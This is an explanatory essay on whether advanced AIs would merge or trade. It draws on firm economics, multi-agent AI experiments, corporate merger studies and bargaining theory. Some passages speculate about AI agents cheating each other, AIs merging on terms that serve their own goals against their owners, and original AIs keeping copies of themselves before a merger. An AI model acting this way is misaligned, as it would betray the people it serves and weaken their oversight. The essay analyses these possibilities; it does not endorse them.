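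Being able to copy firms also wouldn't necessarily reduce their number. If investors could buy copies of a successful automated company, the economy might fill up with near-identical competitors. Patel also points out a new agency cost, since the AIs running a company would know almost everything about it while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. Conflict with the owners might therefore get worse even if conflict among the staff disappeared.

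The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* goes further than Patel and asks why highly capable AIs would remain separate enough to need trade at all. People use prices and contracts because they can't read each other's minds or copy each other's skills. An AI that had mastered contract law could share the relevant weights with another AI as easily as sending a file. Readers replied that sharing may be harder than this, because if instances keep learning by changing their own weights, a skill learned by one may not work in another. Using another AI's weights also carries risks similar to those of installing someone else's software, since the weights may be hard to integrate or may contain something harmful. Another reader asked how AIs would check each other's commitments when some of them had learned to cheat. The difficulty of sharing skills is a reason to run several specialised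 instances, but they could all still have the same goal. Cheating is a more direct obstacle to unification, because AIs with different goals would have to trust each other before they could unify.

### Cheaper markets

AI could also make it cheaper to deal with outsiders. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. An agent can ask for hundreds of quotes at once and read every review. It can also start bargaining over a holiday home 18 months ahead, because it uses computing power instead of its owner's time. It could ask an employer about maternity leave for a job applicant who would rather not be seen asking.

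Shahidi and colleagues predict big shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but don't say in which direction. If agents lowered the cost of using the market but not the cost of organizing work inside firms, Coase's theory would predict smaller firms that buy more from outside. The paper also describes ways agents could make markets worse. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive so many applications that choosing between them becomes harder. Sellers may respond to agents' comparison shopping by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

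The same technology can lead to both predictions. An agent that can negotiate with a supplier at low cost can probably supervise a department at low cost too. As with Coase's telephone, the outcome depends on which cost falls more. Suppose a task costs 8 to arrange through the market and 5 to organise inside a firm.

| Change | Market cost | Inside cost | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | Inside, by 3 |
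| Both costs halve | 4 | 2.5 | Inside, by 1.5 |
| Market cost falls by three-quarters, inside cost by half | 2 | 2.5 | Market, by 0.5 |
| Both costs fall by 99 per cent | 0.08 | 0.05 | Inside, by 0.03 |

The market cost starts at 1.6 times the inside cost, so trade becomes cheaper only if the factor by which the market cost falls is more than 1.6 times the factor for the inside cost. In the third row, the market cost falls by a factor of 4 and the inside cost by a factor of 2. The first factor is twice the second, so trade is cheaper.

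The comparison may eventually stop mattering much. In the last row, where AI makes both options nearly free, the firm saves only 0.03 by doing the task itself, and a small tax advantage or a competition law could outweigh that. Dai's argument mostly concerns the inside cost and Shahidi's the market cost, so neither alone is enough to predict whether firms will grow. Hold-up could keep the market cost high even when searching is free. For example, a refinery's AI can find a pipeline company in seconds, but the AI can still threaten to walk away from the deal once the pipeline is built.

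### Can head office know enough?

Hayek argued that central planners lack the knowledge that people on the spot have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether powerful AI would change this. They apply Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to cases such as a café chain. A manager who has learned what her neighbourhood likes to eat can't hand that knowledge to headquarters. If she owns the café, she can profit from the knowledge even if her deal with the chain breaks down, so she has more reason to acquire it. Owning the café would give headquarters no extra reason to invest, because the building is useless without her knowledge. In their model, it is therefore better for her to own the café.

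AI could weaken this case for local ownership in two ways. It could turn what she knows into data that headquarters can store and copy, and it could let headquarters process information about many more cafés at once. In the model, central ownership is better if

*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can process. The multiplier *λ* measures how much more an investment is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés. The fraction *α* is how much of an investment's value a manager could get without headquarters. In a chain of 100 cafés with an *α* of 0.2, suppose headquarters can process information about only 20. Coordination then has to make investments about six times as valuable to meet the condition. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, coordination has to make them only about 20 per cent more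 valuable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership could also be better at lower values.

In the 1980s, long before modern AI, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to direct when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. This shows that computers can centralise decisions within one firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. That decline fits the prediction that firms will grow larger, but it could have other causes.

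In the model, local ownership is useful mainly because it gives managers an incentive to invest. That applies to AI managers only if they have separate interests. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nevertheless expect some decisions to stay local even if AIs make all of them. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions, because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Contracts between machines would also have gaps, so separate AIs might still need control over particular assets. And if headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy, local managers could use it to run things without headquarters. On balance, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect much more centralisation.

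Someone also has to check the AIs' work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so growth becomes limited by how much humans can afford to verify. This applies both inside firms and in markets. Suppose checking accounts for 2 of the market cost of 8 and 1 of the inside cost of 5, and AI makes everything else free. Doing the task inside is still cheaper, at 1 instead of 2, but only because a company can check its own agents more easily than a supplier's. That is plausible, because a company can read its own agents' records, while a supplier may refuse to share theirs. Expensive verification would weaken Dai's argument for merging, since the successor's goals are among the hardest things to check.

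### What it costs AI agents to work together

Teams of AI agents already exist, so researchers can measure some of these costs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent directed the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a lead agent with debate. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and the researchers aimed to give each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. The table shows the average success rate of single agents and of the best kind of team.

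| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Using a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Teams did best where the parts of a task were independent. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and a lead agent put the findings together. In the crafting game, based on Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see. Teams whose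 agents worked separately did worst in this game, performing 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Across all the tasks and teams, using a team instead of a single agent lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent.

Working together also took many more turns of reasoning. A single agent needed about 7 per task, a team with a lead agent 28, and a team that combined a leader with discussion among equals 44. Doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of turns. Most teams were copies of one model working on the same task, and no agent had anything to gain from the others' loss. Shah was therefore right, at least for these models, that agents with shared aims still need substantial effort to coordinate. Kim and colleagues also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per unit of text processed as teams with a leader. This is hard to reconcile with their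 statement that all the systems had the same budget, so the number of turns is the safer measure.

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This is tentative, because the statistical effect behind it became uncertain once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. On two of the sets, they tested each combination of model and team on 20 tasks. They also tried no more than nine agents at once, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, so newer models may be able to work in far larger groups.

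Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported a larger gain from a team that searched the web. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's own test. For example, the team could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among helpers. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

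The team needed much more computing to do this, measured in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Anthropic found that a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many as a chat. If those figures held on the test, the team used about 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agent for 1.9 times the score, or about half the score per token. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. In a separate analysis of a web-search test, the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance. This may be why Kim and colleagues found a gain of only 9 per cent on web searches when they tried to hold the budget constant, although the two groups also used different tests and models.

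Early versions of Anthropic's system had problems similar to those in human teams. The lead agent created 50 helpers for simple questions, and helpers distracted each other with too many updates. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research a computer chip shortage, one helper studied the car industry's shortage in 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic reduced these problems by telling the lead agent to give each helper a clear goal and boundaries. In 2025 the company still considered teams of agents a poor fit for most programming, because fewer parts of the work can be done at the same time.

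### One owner, one task

These experiments measure part of the cost of doing work inside a firm. All the agents in a team worked for one owner on one task, so the results help that owner decide whether to use one agent or several. They don't show what it would have cost to buy the same work from another company's agents. The financial teams that beat single agents show that dividing work inside a firm can help, but they aren't evidence that trade does.

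Agents with different goals would have other problems. A seller might accept anything above $40 for a part, and a buyer might pay up to $60. If their agents shared one goal, they could tell each other these figures and complete the sale. If each agent wants the best price for its own side, the seller's agent may insist on $55 while the buyer's agent stops at $50, and they lose a deal worth $20 to the two sides combined. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested had no such reason to mislead one another, no contracts to break, and no investments that a partner could exploit to demand better terms.

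A fairer comparison would give pairs of agents the same private information and the same possible deals, but score some pairs jointly and score each agent separately in the others. The difference in the value of the deals they completed would show how much value is lost to conflicting goals. The researchers could then see whether better models reduce that loss faster than they reduce the loss from working as a team.

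Even a large difference would not make unification easy when the agents have different owners. A single owner who finds that one agent does a job better than four can switch off the other three. But two companies whose agents would do better as one have to agree on what the new agent should want and who will control it before they can save anything.

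## How often do corporate mergers fail, and would the causes apply to AI?

Companies that want to combine already face questions like these, since buyer and seller must agree on a price and on who will be in charge. By a common estimate, 70 to 90 per cent of corporate mergers and acquisitions fail. How much we can infer about AI from this estimate depends on what counts as failure and what causes it.

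### Where the estimate comes from

The often-quoted version comes from Christensen, Alton and colleagues, who wrote that "study after study" puts the failure rate in that range. But studies of merger failure don't all measure the same thing. Aberger, who questions the belief that most mergers fail, lists four studies by management consultancies.

| Consultancy | What counted as failure | Share that failed |
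|---|---|---|
| KPMG | The merger created no value for shareholders | 83% |
| McKinsey | A programme of acquisitions didn't earn back its cost of capital | 61% |
| A.T. Kearney | A deal worth over $1 billion reduced shareholder value | 58% |
| Mercer | The merged company's returns lagged its industry's average | 57% |

KPMG's figure is the highest partly because it includes deals that made no difference to shareholders; only 53 per cent of all the deals destroyed value. Mercer's 57 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because roughly half of merged companies would lag their industry's average even if mergers had no effect.

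*New McKinsey research challenges conventional M&A wisdom* gives another figure of 70 per cent, for the approximate share of mergers that bring in less extra revenue than expected. By this measure, a merger that promised $100 million in new sales and delivered $80 million has failed. Companies are better at predicting savings. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Get Mergers and Acquisitions Right* cites a study in which companies achieved, on average, 60 to 90 per cent of the cost savings they planned.

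Lev and Gu (2024) published the largest recent study, *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years. Here’s why 70-75% fail*. They examined whether acquisitions worldwide had achieved aims such as faster sales growth, lower costs and a steady share price for the buyer, and found that the failure rate had risen over time. The consultancy Bain seems less sure of the trend. It has said that 50 to 75 per cent of acquisitions destroy shareholder value, but has also published a white paper called *How Companies Got So Good at M&A*.

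Even a carefully measured failure rate needs a comparison. CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2024) recounts how the head of an investment bank, asked about failed mergers in the early 1980s, replied that businesses built from scratch often fail too. But Lev and Gu report that developing a company's own products or forming a partnership often brings a higher return than buying another firm.

### A bad deal for the buyer can be a good merger

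Several of these measures cover only the gains or losses of the buyer's shareholders. Kaplan (2006), in *Mergers and Acquisitions*, explains why this is misleading, using an example of two companies worth $10 billion each that would be worth $22 billion combined. If one pays $15 billion for the other, its shareholders lose $3 billion, even though the merger creates $2 billion in value. The table adds two lower prices to his example.

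| Price | Buyer's shareholders | Target's shareholders | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | +$1 billion | +$1 billion | +$2 billion |
| $12 billion | 0 | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |
| $15 billion | −$3 billion | +$5 billion | +$2 billion |

The combined business is the same in every row. A higher price only moves money from the buyer's shareholders to the target's, so the buyer's loss doesn't show that the two companies work badly together.

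Economists usually estimate these gains and losses from changes in share prices in the few days around the announcement, after subtracting the change they would normally expect. Andrade, Mitchell and Stafford (2001) did this for American deals from 1973 to 1998 in *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers*. Their sample contained 4,256 deals, and targets gained an average of 16 per cent over three days, according to Papadopoulos, Subeniotis and Tampakoudis (2008) in *The Wealth Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions to Target-Companies in USA*. EventStudyTools' *Event Studies in M&A Research* reports that buyers lost about 0.7 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. Buyers and targets together gained about 2 per cent.

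The combined figure is positive because the target's gain outweighs the buyer's loss, even though targets are usually much smaller than buyers. If a buyer worth $84 billion loses 0.7 per cent and a target worth $16 billion gains 16 per cent, the buyer loses about $0.6 billion and the target gains about $2.6 billion, a combined gain of about $2 billion. Kaplan notes that when Andrade and his co-authors followed prices from 20 days before the announcement until the deal closed, the combined gain was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. EventStudyTools also cites a later review in which the buyer's shares rose in only 40 per cent of deals. Counting the rest as failures would give a failure rate of 60 per cent, even if the average merger created value.

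A buyer can gain little from a merger even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose three companies could each get $2 billion of extra value from a target worth $10 billion. They will bid against each other until the price is close to $12 billion, and the winner will keep almost nothing. If one could get $2 billion and the other two only $1 billion each, it could win by paying slightly more than $11 billion and keep nearly $1 billion. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* (Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov, 2026) finds that buyers do better when the gains are unique to them. Dessaint, Eckbo and Golubov think the total gains from mergers have grown but become less specific to one buyer.

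### Large losses, later profits and resale

A few mergers are disastrous. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, found that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around announcements from 1998 to 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar their companies spent. In a 2003 draft, they traced the loss to 87 of the 4,136 deals, which together lost $397 billion, while the other deals gained $157 billion. Counting each deal equally, the buyer's share price still rose by an average of 0.69 per cent.

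These losses were more than transfers to the targets' shareholders, because the combined value of buyers and publicly traded targets fell by $134 billion over the same four years. But bad combinations explain only part of the losses. In the 87 deals, buyers' shareholders lost an average of $2.31 per dollar spent, while buying something worthless would lose only $1. Moeller and colleagues conclude that investors had probably also lowered their opinion of the buyer's existing business. Many of these buyers had very highly valued shares, and a company that pays with its own shares may be signalling that it thinks they are overpriced.

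Economists disagree about whether the stock market's reaction to a merger announcement predicts how the merger turns out. Kaplan prefers it to other measures, partly because deals that later turned out badly had received a worse reaction. In *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020) found no correlation between the reaction and later outcomes, and suggest that news about the buyer outweighs news about the deal. Investors may also have guessed that a merger was coming, so part of the gain may already have been in the price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Real Merger Gains* (2021) describes evidence that news of merger talks leaks.

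Results over several years are hard to judge because nobody can see how the buyer would have done without the merger. In *Winning by Losing*, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters compared the winners and losers of close bidding contests. Since both companies had a real chance of buying the target, the loser's results show roughly how the winner would have done without it. Lev and Gu report that losers' shares did 20 to 25 per cent better than winners' over the next three years. This is some of the strongest evidence that an acquisition can harm the buyer, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of combining companies, because a contest can push up the price and contested takeovers may not be typical.

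Studies disagree about how mergers affect profits. David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer found that businesses earning 11.5 per cent of their assets a year before a takeover earned about 3 percentage points less than comparable businesses afterwards. Andrade and his co-authors found that merged companies' profit margins, measured against their industry's, rose from 2.9 to 3.2 per cent. Kaplan doubts that this increase is statistically significant and describes the results of such studies as "all over the map".

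Profits can also rise because a merged company charges more. In a study of American manufacturing plants, Blonigen and Pierce (2016) found that mergers raised markups, the gap between price and cost, but found little evidence that plants became more productive. Kaplan's earlier review had found almost no sign in share-price studies that merged companies charged more, so this question isn't settled. Productivity does sometimes improve. Braguinsky and colleagues (2015) studied Japanese cotton mills around 1900 and found that better-run companies bought mills with good machinery but poor management of stock and demand. Under the new owners, the mills kept less unsold stock and used more of their capacity, which raised productivity and profit.

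Resale is the most relevant measure of whether mergers last. *The Success of Acquisitions* (Kaplan and Weisbach, 1992) followed large acquisitions completed between 1971 and 1982. By the end of 1989, buyers had sold off almost 44 per cent of the targets. But only 34 to 50 per cent of the sales that could be classified were unsuccessful. If the classified sales were typical, about 15 to 22 per cent of all the acquisitions ended in an unsuccessful sale. The other sellers had often done reasonably well, for instance by improving a business and selling it for more.

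### Would AIs overpay?

In 1986 the economist Richard Roll suggested that overconfidence leads many buyers to pay too much. Buyers can easily overpay in an auction even when bidders' estimates are right on average. Suppose a target is worth $100 million and five bidders estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, having overestimated the value by $20 million. Careful bidders allow for this "winner's curse" by bidding less than their estimates, but overconfident bidders trust their estimates too much to do so.

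An AI that buys companies could make the same mistake, because its estimates will also contain errors. Training might teach it to lower its bids. If all five bidders used the same AI model and the same information, they would probably make similar estimates, so the winner would no longer be the most optimistic of a varied group. But if the model overvalued the target, none of the rival bids would reveal the error.

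When two AIs merge, though, there may be no purchase price to overpay. Instead, they agree on how much weight their successor will give to each one's goals. An AI that overestimates what its partner brings might accept 40 per cent of the weight when it could have had 50. Like the extra $3 billion in Kaplan's example, this is a transfer from one party to the other, and it doesn't make the successor less capable. But AIs could also misjudge what they could achieve together, which would be a real failure of combination.

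Managers may also buy companies for their own benefit, which is a form of agency cost. The economist Michael Jensen argued that when a company's shares are overvalued, its managers may make acquisitions to justify the price. Lev and Gu point out that many chief executives receive a bonus just for completing a deal and that running a larger company usually brings higher pay. They also found that chief executives who buy many companies keep their jobs four to five years longer than those who buy few.

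An AI that controls its own resources has no shareholders to exploit, so this cause would disappear if it merged on its own behalf. An AI that manages a company for people could still have the problem. If its developers rewarded it for each completed acquisition, it might learn to pursue even bad ones. Human managers can sell their company against shareholders' interests, but an AI might also agree to combine its mind with another AI's, which people can't do, on terms that suited its own goals and left its owners worse off.

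### What the buyer can't see

A seller knows more about its company than a buyer does. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of HP, the computer maker, which bought the software company Autonomy for $11 billion in 2011. A year later, HP wrote off $8.8 billion after allegations that Autonomy had misrepresented its accounts. Verizon was luckier when it bought Yahoo in 2017. Yahoo's data breaches came to light before the deal closed, and Verizon got $350 million off the price.

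AIs could inspect each other far more thoroughly than companies can. One AI could give another a copy of itself to run through a million test cases, which no company can do. But the most important thing to learn about a merger partner is its goals, and good behaviour in tests can't prove what those are. Whether any other check could is a separate problem.

Inspection also creates a greater risk for AIs than for companies. A company that opens its books to a possible buyer reveals secrets but keeps its staff and factories. An AI that hands over its weights gives the other side everything needed to run it, and the other side may keep a working copy if the talks collapse. AIs that don't trust each other might therefore reveal too little and either miss a good partner or merge with a bad one. Hidden information could be as serious a problem for them as it is for companies, even if they were much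 better at analysing what they were shown.

### Two groups with different words for the same picture

Cultural conflict is a popular explanation for failed mergers. The German carmaker Daimler-Benz was managed formally when it merged with Chrysler, whose managers were more relaxed. Chrysler had been the most profitable American carmaker, but soon after the merger it began to lose money, and many of its executives and engineers left. *Lost in Translation?* by Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi suggests that different values can cause mistrust and misunderstanding. For example, employees in some cultures question their superiors more freely than employees in others.

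Culture is hard to prove as the cause in such cases, because merged companies differ in many other ways. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, therefore created tiny firms in a laboratory, using students from two American universities. In each firm, a manager and an employee had the same 16 pictures of offices. Each round, the researchers marked eight pictures for the manager, who had to describe them so that the employee could pick them out in the right order. Both earned more if they finished quickly. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles each time.

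At first the descriptions were long. One pair first described a picture as two men and a woman looking at computers with charts on them, and also described their ties and hair. After several rounds, they called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling". One pair named a picture after a professor who looked like a man in it, so the name was useless to anyone who hadn't taken his class. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

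The researchers then merged pairs of firms. For ten more rounds, a manager from one firm described the pictures to two employees at once, one from each firm. The average time rose to 130 seconds. In all 11 sessions, the first five rounds after the merger were slower than the last five before it. The manager's old partner slowed down too, because the explanations were longer.

| Rounds | Average time |
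|---|---|
| Last five before the merger | 52 seconds |
| First five after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Next five after the merger | 61 seconds |

In five other sessions, groups of three that worked together from the start were as fast as the pairs, so having an extra listener didn't explain the delay.

Before the merger, the students saw both firms' past times and guessed how long the merged firm would take. The student whom the merger would leave out could earn up to $10 for an accurate guess. The average guess was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 guesses were too low. Afterwards, the students tended to blame each other. Employees whose firm had been taken over rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 on average and the new manager's at 4.8. One manager kept identifying a picture by its coffee mugs, while the new employee knew it as "cupboard in back".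 When the employee asked whether there was a cupboard, the manager told her to just look for the mugs.

The merger also saved labour, since three people now did the work of four. Weber and Camerer therefore calculate that the merged firm would break even at 69 seconds a round, which it did from the sixth round. Three people working for 111 seconds use 333 seconds of labour, compared with 208 for four people working for 52 seconds, so the merged firm lost 125 seconds in each of the first five rounds. It saved 25 seconds in each of the next five, and at that speed it would have needed about 20 more rounds to recover the rest. So whether this merger failed depends on how long the firm keeps working after it.

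Real companies are much more complicated than an experiment with three students and a set of pictures, and Weber and Camerer describe shared words as only one part of culture. But the experiment's simplicity makes its result more useful for thinking about AI. Everyone in the merged firm earned more by being quick, so conflicting aims can't have been the main problem. This supports Shah's objection to Dai that sharing knowledge takes effort even when everyone has the same aims.

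### Private codes inside AI models

Copies of one AI model start out with the same internal code, so they would avoid much of this trouble until they had learned different things. Separately trained models would face a new form of it. Many units in a neural network respond to features of the input, and training can assign the same feature to different units in different models. Suppose the first unit of one model responds to fire damage and the second to flood damage, while in another model the order is reversed. If an engineer averages the two models' weights, both units will respond partly to fire and partly to flood, and the blended model won't be able to tell the two kinds of damage apart.

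The engineer could fix this example by swapping the second model's units before averaging, but real models may not match so neatly. One might have a single category for storm damage while the other has separate categories for wind and water, and no reordering would make them match. This resembles two groups that notice different things about the same picture, and it would happen even if the models had identical goals.

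AIs that can't combine their weights could still talk in ordinary language, as the students did when their private words failed, but they would lose some of the speed that makes combining attractive. They could also train a new model on both models' work, which takes computing power and might lose skills that the work doesn't capture. Both methods would probably get easier with practice, and AIs could go through 30 rounds of a picture task much faster than people. Incompatible codes may therefore be a short-lived problem for AIs, provided that they don't give up too early. Some of the students mistook a partner's confusion for incompetence, and an AI that mistook it for bad faith might break off a union that would have worked.

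### Why companies keep merging

Companies keep making acquisitions despite this record. Lev and Gu count 1,200 to 1,500 a year in the United States and about 5,000 worldwide, worth around $2 trillion. Some of these deals happen because they benefit the people who decide on them, whether or not the buyer's shareholders gain. Others may be reasonable bets. If a successful merger gains $10 million and a failed one loses $2 million, a 70 per cent failure rate still leaves an average gain of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = $1.6 million. From 1998 to 2001, by contrast, a very small number of disastrous deals lost more than all the others gained.

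The 70 per cent failure rate is a poor estimate of the chance that merged AIs would fail, because part of it reflects high prices and managers' incentives, which might not apply to AIs. Hidden information and incompatible codes are better reasons to expect trouble, but no study of mergers isolates how many failures they cause. The failure rate also doesn't show that AIs would stay separate. Companies merge despite it, and AIs might too if each expected to gain or feared being left behind.

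Companies usually stay joined even when their merger disappoints someone. In Kaplan and Weisbach's sample, more than half of the acquired companies still belonged to their buyers at least seven years later. An AI formed by merging could likewise work less well than its makers hoped and still remain a single agent. The original AIs might save copies of themselves in case the merger failed, but by then the successor would control the computers needed to run them.

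## Could AIs merge by combining their goals and verifying the result?

When two companies merge, the new board can't add together what the two workforces want or directly check who has accepted the new plan, so it has to rely on pay and supervision. AIs might be able to combine their goals and verify that their successor pursues them. Dai's argument that merging would be more efficient than trading depends on both steps, and critics have raised serious objections to each.

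### Adding up two sets of goals

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows down what a combined goal can look like. It assumes that every member of a group ranks options by expected score, that the group as a whole does the same, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. For two AIs, A and B, this means

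*U* = *w*<sub>A</sub> × *U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub> × *U*<sub>B</sub>

where *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are the scores that each AI gives an outcome, and the weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> determine how much each AI's goals count.

Suppose the successor can bring about one of three outcomes. The first is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, the second is worth 10 to B and nothing to A, and the third is a compromise worth 7 to each. With equal weights of 0.5, the weighted sum is 5 for either extreme and 7 for the compromise, so the successor picks the compromise, and would do so unless one side's weight rose above 0.7.

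Suppose the successor scores each outcome by how well the worse-off AI does, which might seem fairer. It must choose between a certain 4 for each AI and a coin toss that gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. One AI gets nothing however the coin lands, so the toss scores 0 and the successor takes the certain 4. A and B would both have preferred the toss, from which each expects 5. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this reasoning to an AI that serves all of humanity, and warns that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead it to a choice that is bad for everyone.

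The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A successor that gave A's goals a weight of 1 and B's a weight of 0 would satisfy it, though B would have no reason to help build one.

### The cake objection

Richard Ngo, an independent AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks weighted sums are too inflexible for merging. His example is two agents who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. If the cake has ten slices, the successor scores the possible divisions as follows.

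| Slices for A and B | Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 5 |

No weights make the successor prefer an even split of the cake. With equal weights, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one side. With any other weights, one side is certain to get everything. A and B can't solve this by telling the successor to value fairness between them, because neither of their utility functions includes fairness.

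Readers replied that such agents have less reason to object than it seems. An agent that values cake in proportion to the amount doesn't mind risk, so a half chance of ten slices is as good to it as five slices for certain. It may even do better if one AI gets everything. Suppose the successor has ten units of flour a day. Each day, a slice takes one unit for the AI that is easier to supply and two for the other, and each AI is easier to supply half the time. If the successor splits the flour evenly, one AI gets 5 slices and the other 2.5, so each averages 3.75 a day. If it gives all the flour to the AI that is easier to supply, each averages 5.

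The problem also disappears if each extra slice matters less than the one before. For example, if each AI's score is the square root of its number of slices, equal weights lead to an even split, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give A about 6.9 slices and B about 3.1. A small change in the weights then changes the split only slightly. It is unknown whether AIs' goals would have diminishing returns.

For goals without diminishing returns, one proposal is to choose the weights at random, with A and B bargaining over the chances instead of the weights. In an even deal, a fair coin would decide whether the successor favoured A or B, and each would get five slices on average. Ngo objects that whoever lost the toss would have a strong incentive to back out. The loser could do so if A and B tossed the coin while they still controlled their own computers, but not if the successor tossed it after taking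 over everything.

### Bargaining over the weights

A and B still have to agree on the weights or the chances. The mathematician John Nash proposed a general solution to such problems in 1950. Under his solution, the two sides choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, with each side's gain measured against what it would get without a deal.

Suppose that without a deal, A and B would fight over the ten slices and destroy five of them, leaving A with 4 and B with 1. Merging saves those five slices. The product of the two sides' gains is largest when each gains 2.5, because 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, while gains of 3 and 2 give 6. A therefore gets 6.5 slices and B gets 3.5. If the successor has to give all the cake to one side, A should have a 65 per cent chance of winning it.

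Nash's solution also avoids a problem with adding utilities, which is that the sum depends on the scale of each AI's scores. An AI that tripled all its scores would act exactly as before, so nobody can tell the right scale from its behaviour. In the example with three outcomes, if B's scores were three times as high, its favourite outcome would have a sum of 15 and the compromise only 14. Tripling B's scores also triples every product of gains, so Nash's solution picks the same agreement.

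However, the solution rewards threats. If A could get 5 slices from a fight instead of 4, without changing what B would get, its share of the deal would rise from 6.5 to 7. A would gain by building weapons that took less than half a slice to make, even if it never used them. Bluffing could take even fewer resources. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that one side may exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement to get a higher weight.

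Real strengths can be hard to prove. If A has a secret weapon, showing it to B might let B prepare a defence. B could promise to give A's goals more weight if an agreed inspection confirmed the weapon existed, but B would learn from A's request for an inspection that there was something to look for. An AI that accepts too little weight for its goals affects every decision its successor makes, whereas a company that overpays for another loses a fixed sum.

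### When the two sides expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires A and B to agree on how likely different events are. Critch worked out what happens if they don't. In his example, two people disagree about what colour a cake will be, but they could also disagree about the weather. Suppose half a cake is worth 20 to each AI and a whole cake is worth 30. A is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow, and B is 90 per cent sure that it won't.

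| Successor's plan | What A expects | What B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the cake whatever the weather | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to A if it rains, and all to B if it doesn't | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the weather. But a successor with fixed weights wouldn't carry it out. With equal weights, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one side scores 15, so the successor always splits it. If A's weight is above two-thirds, A gets the whole cake even when its forecast is wrong.

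Critch proved that the successor must multiply each side's weight by the probability that side gave to what happened. If it rains, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A's goals now count nine times as much as B's, so A gets the cake. If A and B had made the same forecast, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor and their ratio would not have changed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that works this way and observed it settling bets between the parties it served. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that the result also matters for contracts, treaties and joint ventures.

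These bets could turn an equal merger into something close to a takeover. If A assigns a 60 per cent probability to each day's actual outcome and B assigns it 40 per cent, A's weight will be about 58 times B's after ten days.

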